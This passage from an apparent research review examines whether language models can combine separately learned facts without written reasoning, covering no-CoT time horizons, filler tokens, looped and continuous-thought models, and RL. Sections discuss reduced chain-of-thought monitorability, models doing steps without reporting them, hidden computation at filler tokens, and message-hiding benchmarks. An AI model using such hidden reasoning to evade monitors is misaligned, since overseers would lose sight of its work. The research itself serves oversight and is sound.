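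The bound is very weak for short chains. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (d = 768 and H = 12), 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the bound does not rule out a single layer handling a chain of a million hops. The bound shows that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the evidence for chains of two to four hops comes from the experiments.

### Why one new fact can be enough

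The results on practised second hops can explain why Llama 3 8B did better when only the first fact, Nadia's favourite language, was invented. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, was already in the pretraining data, where it may often have served as a later step. For example, a text might say that a company's engineers chose a language designed by Odersky, without naming Scala. When both facts were invented, the model had no such practice with the second one.

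This explanation fits the evidence but isn't proven. Reversing the experiment would help to separate practice from familiarity. Researchers could fine-tune a model on an invented fact about a real person, such as Odersky's favourite dish, and then ask for the favourite dish of Scala's creator. The model should often succeed if a familiar bridge entity is enough, but fail if it needs practice combining the second fact with others, because it has seen the dish fact only on its own.

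Model editing changes a stored fact by adjusting some of the model's parameters. Ye and colleagues report that standard editing methods work poorly for multi-hop questions, as we would expect if a model keeps two copies of a fact and the edit changes only the one it uses for direct questions. They also cite research that found facts in different layers depending on which hop used them. But edits could also fail for other reasons, such as a new fact fitting badly with the model's other knowledge.

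A model may not need to practise a fact in combination with others before it can combine it. Venuto and Venuto got unpractised facts to work as the second step of a combination by repeating them with a placeholder in front. When they did this for only some of the unpractised facts, accuracy on unpractised combinations rose only partway, and with their larger dataset it did not rise at all by the end of training. So even this simpler kind of practice seems to help mainly the facts that receive it.

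### Does ordinary text provide the practice?

Ye and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised single fact, and assume that this ratio resembles the one in real pretraining data. They think chains of facts are probably more common in such data than isolated facts, and that most entities appear in richly connected contexts, but they measured neither. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace sentences that combine them.

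The experiment with half-invented facts suggests that ordinary text is enough to make at least some facts usable, because whatever let Llama 3 8B use the facts about Scala came from pretraining.

Text that refers to people indirectly may give a model practice at combining facts. To predict the name in "He married Yoko Ono", a model has to work out who "he" is before it looks up the wife. But pronouns alone don't seem to be enough, because Karmim and colleagues' biographies contain sentences such as "He studied Linguistics at Northgate University", and the model still failed for unexposed people. The name is nearby in such texts, so the model may look up the facts when it reads the name and keep them available. A phrase such as "the founder of the Beatles and his wife, Yoko Ono" is probably better practice, because the text may not name Lennon.

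If this is right, models should get much more practice with some facts than with others. Writers refer to famous people and countries in many indirect ways, but they rarely refer indirectly to an obscure chemist or a minor laboratory technique. This would fit the gap between countries and years in the SOCRATES results.

Researchers could check this with an open model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. They could count how often the data states a fact while describing its subject indirectly instead of naming it, and test whether that count predicts how well the model uses the fact as a second hop. A stronger test would train two models on text that differs only in whether it includes those indirect descriptions.

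The answer would also show when a filter that targets only the conclusion also removes practice in using the second premise as a later step. If the bridge entity is as famous as Lennon, plenty of practice would remain. If it is obscure, the deleted passages may have been the only text that provided this practice. The model would then have seen the two facts only separately, and small models consistently fail to combine such facts.

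## What recent models can do without written reasoning

Experiments on small models help explain why latent composition fails, but a developer would apply a conclusion-only filter to a much larger model. Researchers have recently begun to measure what the largest models can do when they have to answer immediately. Most of these tests mix factual questions with maths, code and puzzles, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at combining facts.

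### Measuring tasks by human time

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. These cover maths, coding, knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing out reasoning before answering.

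To compare such different tasks, the researchers rated difficulty by the time a person takes with pencil, paper and a calculator but no language model. Some benchmarks already had recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones.

For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve, which falls as tasks get longer:

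P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a ln t + b)))

Here t is the human time, a is a negative number that sets how steeply the curve falls, and b sets where it falls. The 50% time horizon, exp(−b/a), is the value of t at which the model gets half the questions right. For GPT-5.5 it is about 3 minutes.

The no-CoT horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that the horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days for models that can reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues think this is because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

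As a check, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used to answer it correctly in eight attempts. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reached 50% accuracy at about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini never answered correctly, which may have removed some that depend on obscure facts.

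All these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the one-year doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and the interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The trend remained when the researchers dropped any single model or kept only questions with measured human times. It also roughly agrees with an earlier measurement limited to maths, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling every nine months.

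### How much of the suite tests recall?

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall of facts, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. A later study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, lists 37 of the benchmarks by name. Judging by their names, four depend heavily on remembered knowledge. Two contain questions from A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, one contains graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and one contains crossword clues. Others, such as the benchmarks on computer commands, also need some remembered facts.

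A model may score higher on these benchmarks only because it has learned more facts, not because it combines them better. The time a person needs is also a poor measure of how difficult a recall question is. A person can finish a long calculation by spending more time on it, but someone who doesn't know who performed "Imagine" won't work it out in ten minutes. Someone who does know can answer in a second or two. The time therefore depends mostly on what the person knows, not on how many steps the question needs.

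### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, that the set of tasks Astra can do without CoT is "greatly expanded compared to prior models". These include tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, with no other output in which the model could write its reasoning. OpenAI gives no figure of its own, but refers to a measurement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested the model before its release.

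AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI had limited time for testing and warns that the estimate may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the team behind the broader suite, reports Astra's results on it. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite contained too few long tasks to show where the model starts to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, but it was so flat (a = −0.28) that small changes in the data can change the 2.5-hour estimate a lot.

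The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The curve became steeper (a = −0.55) and crossed 50% at 19 minutes. When they instead left out benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, the curve crossed 50% at 9 minutes. Their best guess for the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some of the longer tasks, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

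Even 8 minutes would put Astra, which came out in September 2026, well ahead of the earlier trend. Ward and colleagues had projected about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 by 2030. A developer who had used that trend to estimate how long models would remain weak without CoT would have been wrong within months.

For a filter, the kinds of tasks on which Astra improved matter more than its overall horizon. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on the four benchmarks that depend heavily on recall and the five that the team groups as abstract reasoning.

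| Benchmark | Type | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level, multiple choice | recall | 81% | 89% |
| A-level, text answers | recall | 69% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond | recall | 64% | 89% |
| Crossword | recall | 14% | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | abstract reasoning | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | abstract reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| N-hop lookup | abstract reasoning | 63% | 100% |
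| Sally-Anne (tracking false beliefs) | abstract reasoning | 59% | 99% |

The average gain was 13 percentage points on the recall benchmarks and 50 points on abstract reasoning. Part of the difference is because GPT-5.5 already did well on the A-level questions, which left less room for improvement. But there was plenty of room on the crosswords, and Astra gained only 10 points there. In abstract reasoning tasks such as ARC-AGI, where the model has to find the rule behind a set of coloured grids, the prompt supplies all the material. So most of Astra's progress seems to be in working through material in the prompt.

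Astra answered every question in the N-hop lookup benchmark correctly, with chains of up to ten hops. But the benchmark may not test whether models can combine learned facts, because the word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the links of the chain. In *ImplicitHop*, models could follow three hops almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but struggled when they had to recall the facts from memory.

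### Google's statement on Gemini 4 Argon

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models". Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, here by reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind adds that Argon's chain of thought is still legible and informative.

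This statement is weaker than OpenAI's because it doesn't say that Argon can do more without CoT. A model can become harder to monitor by writing less. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's fall in measured CoT monitorability to shorter chains of thought that often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. A model may write less because it no longer needs the steps, because it skips steps that would have helped, or because it does steps without reporting them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes lower monitorability but does not repeat the claim about tasks done without CoT.

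Neither company says how often its model combines separately learned facts. OpenAI's statement is the more relevant, and AISI's measurement supports it, but only for maths. Both companies describe these changes as problems for oversight, so they have little reason to exaggerate them. Their statements are good evidence that something has changed, but don't show how much of the change concerns facts.

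### Room to compute in meaningless tokens

A user can also help a model answer without written reasoning by placing filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. A year later, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only with special training.

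Recent large models can do it without that training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task. The table gives accuracy without filler and with the best or near-best filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
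| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-hop letter question | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Value of a variable defined through another | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, so the two models' results in the last row aren't comparable. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet read anything to work on. Filler helped Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model, slightly on the letter questions (from 43% to 47%) but not on addition.

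Filler can also help reasoning-trained models. With written reasoning switched off, Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose with filler from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. When Brauer and colleagues told the model not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

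The letter questions come closest to latent composition. In one example, the model has to give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, so the bridge entity is Chandigarh. But only the first step requires recalling a fact about the world. For the second, the model needs to know how the name is spelled, which it can learn from any text that spells words out or includes questions about their letters. Spelling is therefore quite different from a second fact that, after filtering, appears only in a different document from the first.

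The scores also don't measure latent composability as defined earlier. The one-fact sums are the only questions for which Brauer and colleagues describe checking that the models knew the individual facts, so a wrong answer on the letter questions may mean that the model didn't know the capital. The model may also occasionally guess correctly, since many place names end in "a".

### What happens at the dots

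Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 when it was asked to add two elements' atomic numbers, with ten dots between the question and the answer. When the model answered correctly, they could usually read the first element's atomic number at the first few dots and the second element's at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, they could still read both atomic numbers but not the sum, so it had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

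The information the model encoded at the dots affected its answers. The researchers showed this with questions that asked for the sum of one fact and a number, by copying the internal states at 100 dots from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

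The failed sums resemble the two-hop failures in which Biran and colleagues could still read the bridge entity. But in a sum, neither lookup depends on the other. The model can retrieve the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon at the same time and then add them. In a two-hop question, it has to find the bridge entity before it can look up the second fact, so a model could become much better at sums and still fail at two-hop questions.

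Filler does not remove that difficulty, because it adds positions but no layers. Information from one dot can reach a later dot only at a higher layer. If the bridge entity first appears at layer 30 of one dot, a later dot can use it from layer 31 onwards but can't run it through the lower layers, where the second fact may be stored. Writing "Chandigarh" makes this possible, because the model then processes the name starting from the first layer.

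The results for the equations fit this account. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 computed the intermediate values one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. Brauer and colleagues conclude that this looks more like a single forward pass with extra space than like a written derivation. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a visual comparison for one task.

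Filler tokens may help most when a model can do several pieces of work at once or needs more attempts at a step it can almost do. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, 100 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy in competition maths by 9.5 points, from 77%. On GPQA Diamond, which relies more on knowledge, the gain was 3.7 points and may have been due to chance. On one set of questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

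An overseer can sometimes detect hidden work of this kind. Brauer and colleagues built a method that reads the internal states at the filler tokens and passes the most prominent words and numbers to another language model, which acts as a judge. With the best judge they tried, the method recovered the intermediate values for 82% to 94% of the questions that the first model answered correctly. When the first model answered incorrectly, the method helped show whether that model had failed to retrieve the facts or to combine them. A developer could use something similar to check whether a model forms an unwanted conclusion internally. But the method needs full access to the model, and the researchers tested it only on tasks whose intermediate steps can be expressed as a word or number.

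### Longer chains of remembered facts

Rohan Subramani's informal test in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* is closer to the question of combining facts. In one group of prompts, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways.

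| How the prompt identifies Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The service reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts per model. He made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

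Each row is one question repeated many times, so a score of 100% means that Astra answers that question reliably, not that it can answer every question with the same number of hops. Astra may also have taken a shortcut. Few airports are named after inventors, so the words "inventor" and "airport" might be enough to produce the right surname without using Belgrade. Astra's accuracy fell as the description of Belgrade grew longer, which suggests that it didn't rely on this shortcut alone, though a longer prompt may also be harder for other reasons.

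The last two rows are the most interesting for a filter. When Subramani replaced the city's name with a reference to Einstein's birthplace, accuracy fell from 62% to 20%, even though Einstein's birth in Ulm is a famous fact. One possible reason comes from the experiments on small models. When the prompt names Ulm, the model can use "the Danube flows through Ulm" as its first step, which needs no special practice. When the prompt names Einstein instead, the same fact becomes the second step, and the model may have had little practice using it that way. A single question with 20 attempts can't confirm this, but researchers could test it by repeating the substitution with many cities and birthplaces.

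### Comparing the horizon with the chains

These questions also show that a time horizon is a poor predictor of performance on chains of facts. Subramani thinks that someone who knew all the facts could answer the questions that are difficult for Astra in under two minutes. Astra should get about 78% of two-minute tasks right, according to the fitted curve with a horizon of 19 minutes, but it scored 20% on the Einstein version. One question can't refute an average over thousands, but this result fits Subramani's view that multi-hop questions are especially hard without CoT.

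General progress and the ability to combine facts are probably still connected. Between Sol and Astra, the maths horizon rose almost ninefold, while the number of hops that Subramani thinks the model can handle roughly doubled. Both increases would follow if Astra can do more steps in sequence before it answers, perhaps because of its reported looped design. But they could also have partly separate causes. For example, better recall of rare facts could help Astra with chains of facts, while more training on competition problems could help it with maths. The two models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which explanation is right.

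The rise in no-CoT horizons is therefore a reason to doubt that failures measured on older models will persist, but it doesn't show how often a new model will combine two particular premises. To measure that, a developer would need two-hop questions about facts that the model demonstrably knows and that do not appear together in its training data. The test should also include prompts with filler tokens, such as dots, because any user can add them and, for some models and tasks, a test without them would underestimate what the model can do.

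## Looped models and other ways to add depth

If GPT-6 Astra can do more steps in sequence before it answers, its reported looped design may be the reason. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers more than once. Looping makes the sequence of layers longer, which filler tokens do not, and lets a model use the same stored fact at more than one point in that sequence.

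### One question in two designs

Suppose a standard model with eight layers has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and its facts about John Lennon, including his marriage, are stored in layers 1 to 4. If the model doesn't identify Lennon as the performer until the end of layer 4, layers 5 to 8 can find his wife only if training has stored a second copy of that fact in them.

A looped model might instead have four layers that run twice. The first pass ends with Lennon, as before. The output of layer 4 then goes back into layer 1 for the second pass. The same layers store the fact that Lennon married Ono, so the second pass can look up Ono. Both designs run eight layers in sequence, but the looped model has half as many layer parameters and needs only one copy of the fact.

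### Facts stored in the parameters

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from looping or just from running more layers. They trained small models from scratch on a dataset of the same size and design as the one Zhang and colleagues used for their small looped transformer, then tested the models on questions that combined two unpractised facts.

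A four-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely, and a standard eight-layer model also failed completely, however long it trained. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice, using as much computation as the eight-layer model, learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data. Running the layers four times reduced this to about 2,000 passes.

The logit lens showed that the eight-layer model could find the bridge entity even for unpractised facts but failed at the second lookup, which fits Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis.

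Looping therefore removed the need to practise each fact as a second step. The models still needed some practice, since they trained on hundreds of thousands of examples that combined other facts. They also learned to combine the practised facts almost perfectly before they could use the unpractised ones. This took thousands of passes through the same data, so it is unclear how much looping would help in ordinary pretraining.

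In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains that grew by one hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. A model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. When the researchers ran more loops after training, without changing any parameters, the model could handle up to 24 hops. These chains used only practised facts, but the result means that a model that fails a test with eight loops may pass it with more.

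Too many loops made the models worse, a problem called overthinking. The correct answer's score first rose relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, then fell as the loops continued. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline but did not prevent it.

### Ouro, a looped language model

Researchers have also trained looped models on ordinary text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48 layers. Both run their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens.

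On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller Ouro scored 48.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 37.3% with 1.7 billion parameters and 51.4% with 4 billion. Ouro's score is impressive for its size, but the models were trained on different data, and the exam doesn't separately test how well they combine facts.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained small models under controlled conditions. They first measured how many facts about invented people a model could memorise. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether or not they looped, so looping did not let them learn more facts.

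It did help them use what they had learned. In one task, a model had to work out expressions such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing any intermediate results. It had to remember the rules of this arithmetic and apply them in the right order. The table gives accuracy on expressions of three lengths.

| Layers | Loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
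|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

All the looped models in the table run 12 layers in total, like the standard model in the last row. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than the standard model's 12 separate layers, but six layers run twice did no better than the standard model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a standard model has to learn the same operation separately at several depths, while a looped model can learn it once.

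Looped models had a similar advantage on three-hop questions about invented people, a task from Yao and colleagues. Six-layer models needed fewer training questions when they looped two or four times than when they ran once. The training questions were a random sample of all the possible ones, so this experiment tests how much practice a model needs overall, not whether it can use a particular fact that it has never practised combining.

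In theory, the number of loops could grow much more slowly than the number of hops. One loop could join neighbouring facts into pairs and the next could join those pairs, so three loops would cover a chain of eight facts. Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified looped model, but their proof doesn't cover the form of attention Ouro uses.

### What the later loops do

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) traced how Ouro processes two-hop questions across its loops. Their prompts described four people, each with a box, and the colour in each box. A prompt might include "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then ask what colour is in Bob's box. The bridge entity in this example is box D.

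Ouro can give an answer after any loop. The smaller version answered 58% of these questions correctly after the first loop and 94% after the third, and the larger version's accuracy rose from 65% to 99.5%. Both answered at least 95% of the single-hop questions correctly after one loop, so the later loops mainly helped them combine the facts.

To find out how, Mu and Wang looked at attention. The model forms a query at the position just before the answer, a set of numbers that determines which parts of the prompt the model attends to. They took the queries from the third loop and put them into the first. This corrected 90% of the smaller model's errors and 97% of the larger model's, counting only questions that the model got right by the third loop. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, which is close to chance with four colours.

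They then copied queries between prompts in which Bob had different boxes. If the query carried the finished answer, the models should have named the colour from the original prompt. The smaller model did so in only 13% of cases and the larger one in 8%. In 45% and 48% of cases, respectively, the models named the colour that Bob's box from the original prompt had in the new prompt. The later query often seems to mean something like "look in box D". But in about a third of cases, the larger model followed the position of a line in the list instead.

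The evidence is weaker for natural questions. With relevant passages in the prompt, the transplanted queries corrected 34% of the larger model's errors, compared with 19% for queries from another question. They had almost no effect on the smaller model. In tests of the larger model, copying queries between questions did not redirect either search. Because all the facts were in the prompt, the study can't show whether Ouro combines facts it has to recall from its parameters.

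### What limits looping

A 24-layer model that runs four times needs roughly as much computation per token as a 96-layer model, but it has only 24 layers of parameters to store facts in. Kohli and colleagues cite a larger pretraining study that found looped models reasoned better but memorised less than other models of the same total depth. A developer who wants a model with broad knowledge may not want that tradeoff.

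Looping also uses more memory, because a model normally keeps separate attention data for each loop. Ouro, which uses four loops, keeps four times as much. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's data while writing its answer, with almost no loss in accuracy on a set of school maths problems, but it still needed the data from all four loops while reading the prompt.

Training can also become unstable. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but the loss jumped and they had to reduce the number to four. They also used larger batches and lower learning rates. Their attempts at reinforcement learning did not significantly improve the model, partly because fast text-generation software is designed for models that use the same amount of computation for every token.

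Running Ouro with more loops than it was trained with did not help, although extra loops did help the small models in the experiments with long chains. A version of the larger Ouro trained on written reasoning scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems with four loops but 39% with eight. Getting better latent composition from Ouro would probably require training it with more loops.

These tests also don't show that a pretrained looped model can use a fact as a second step when its training text only stated that fact and never used it that way. The direct evidence for this ability comes from small models trained from scratch.

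### Continuous thoughts

A continuous-thought model goes further than a looped one. After a forward pass, it feeds its final representation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In the Lennon example, the first pass could produce a vector that stands for Lennon, and the next could start from that vector at layer 1. This gives the model the same access to its lower layers as writing "John Lennon" would, but without producing a readable word. It can repeat this as many times as its developers allow.

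In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026), Liang and Pan examined whether such models work through intermediate steps. They studied CODI, a method that trains a model to replace written reasoning with a few continuous thoughts. The model also solves problems in writing during training, which pushes its internal state just before a direct answer towards the state it reaches after written reasoning.

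The main model had three layers and used six continuous thoughts. At each step, it had to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 14, and the second gives 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. The 14 corresponds to the bridge entity.

On two-step problems, the researchers could read the intermediate number in the model's continuous thoughts. When they blocked attention from the answer position to the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the model was using what it had computed there. On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate numbers. On problems with four or more steps, the researchers could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate numbers.

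Part of the explanation is that taking the remainder after division by 50 often makes earlier steps irrelevant. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, which erases much of the information about earlier inputs. With a prime such as 53, multiplying by anything except zero or another multiple of 53 preserves every earlier difference. When Liang and Pan used primes, accuracy dropped and the signs of intermediate steps weakened or vanished.

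This offers little reassurance for a conclusion-only filter, because a model may need only two steps to reach the unwanted conclusion. But the tested model was solving a type of arithmetic problem it had trained on extensively, and did not have to recall and combine separate facts about the world.

### Measuring computation between readable steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes comparing these designs by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable step. For a standard model that writes out its reasoning, each token counts as readable, so the chain can't be longer than one forward pass.

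Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid arguments about what counts as a layer by breaking the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to each other's depth. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. They calculate upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion.

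The result depends on which steps count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a permissive rule. Roughly, an output counts as readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce it as ordinary text, code or other material that people can understand, even if later training makes the reasoning hard to read. Developers can therefore calculate the depth from a model's design and training plan before training.

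Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the representations, T is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the dimensions of the smaller Ouro (L = 24 and d = 2,048) and a text of 65,536 tokens, each layer contributes 44 + 16 + 17 = 77. For a looped model, we multiply the total by the number of loops, and for a continuous-thought model, by the number of thoughts.

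| Design with 24 layers | Calculation | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 × 77 | 1,848 |
| Looped four times | 4 × 1,848 | 7,392 |
| 100 continuous thoughts | 100 × 1,848 | 184,800 |

These figures aren't comparable with the ones for Gemma 3, because Redwood Research counts a wider range of operations as a single step. They also describe how long a hidden computation could be, not how well a model uses it.

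Depth alone does not determine whether a model can do latent composition. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, a four-layer model that looped twice could combine unpractised facts, but a standard eight-layer model of about the same depth could not. A developer would need to know both a model's depth and whether its later steps can use the facts stored in its earlier layers.

### Astra and forecasts from older models

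According to Davies and Bearman, media reports suggested that Astra uses a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Redwood Research says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor.

Whatever Astra's design is, a forecast that extrapolates from standard models could miss a jump in depth caused by a switch to looping. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown slowly, and that none with ordinary CoT exceeds 17,000. By its estimate, doubling a model's depth with loops would equal years of growth at the usual rate.

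The experiments with unpractised facts show a more serious problem for forecasting. The standard models scored zero on combining these facts however long they trained, so the facts would have seemed safe to leave in the data. But a looped model trained on the same data learned to combine them. A developer who reuses a filtered dataset for a new model could face the same problem, because a filter that worked with the old design might fail with the new one.

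## What reinforcement learning on reasoning changes

Further training can make a model better at using its facts, even without a new design. Reasoning training, which reinforces written reasoning that ends in a correct answer, is now a standard stage of development, and it could matter for a filter in several ways. It could make a model so good at combining facts in writing that it seldom needs latent composition. It might also, as a side effect, make the model better at combining facts in a single forward pass. Developers can deliberately train for this too, by teaching a model to do within the forward pass the steps it would otherwise write out. One model's written reasoning can also become training text for the next, so a single document may contain both premises or the conclusion itself.

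### Combining skills in writing

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a language model that had learned what individual functions do to a string of characters. Reinforcement learning (RL) then taught it to apply pairs of functions it had never seen combined, and it could also apply chains of more than two. Next-token training on the same data produced neither ability. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses the same kind of task, also finds that RL after supervised training improves accuracy on chains of different depths.

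*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems chain several calculations, each needing the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five calculations helped a lot if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those, RL didn't help at all, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

This is probably because RL can only reinforce successes that a model already sometimes produces. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A model that first had supervised practice at combining functions started at about 40%, and RL raised it to about 50% with half the training budget. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original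 model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Training a model on single skills helps it combine them much less than training it on combinations does. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences. Training on sequences did improve it, and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations too. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in maths, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) therefore joins pairs of problems so that the second uses the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these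 pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to combining facts, in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies and asked questions that needed some facts from the model's memory and others from the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's chief editor, and the model would have to recall that editor's business partner and the partner's occupation. The model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning. The table shows its accuracy after supervised fine-tuning alone.

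| Fine-tuning questions | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory and from the prompt, separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combining memory and prompt | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The researchers then used RL to train both versions on the combined questions. The version that had learned the two skills separately improved a lot, and clearly did better on unpractised relations, while the other barely improved. But the "separate" skills already included chains of two to five facts, so RL did not have to teach the model to chain facts from scratch. This fits the finding in *Select and Improve* that RL needs some composition to build on.

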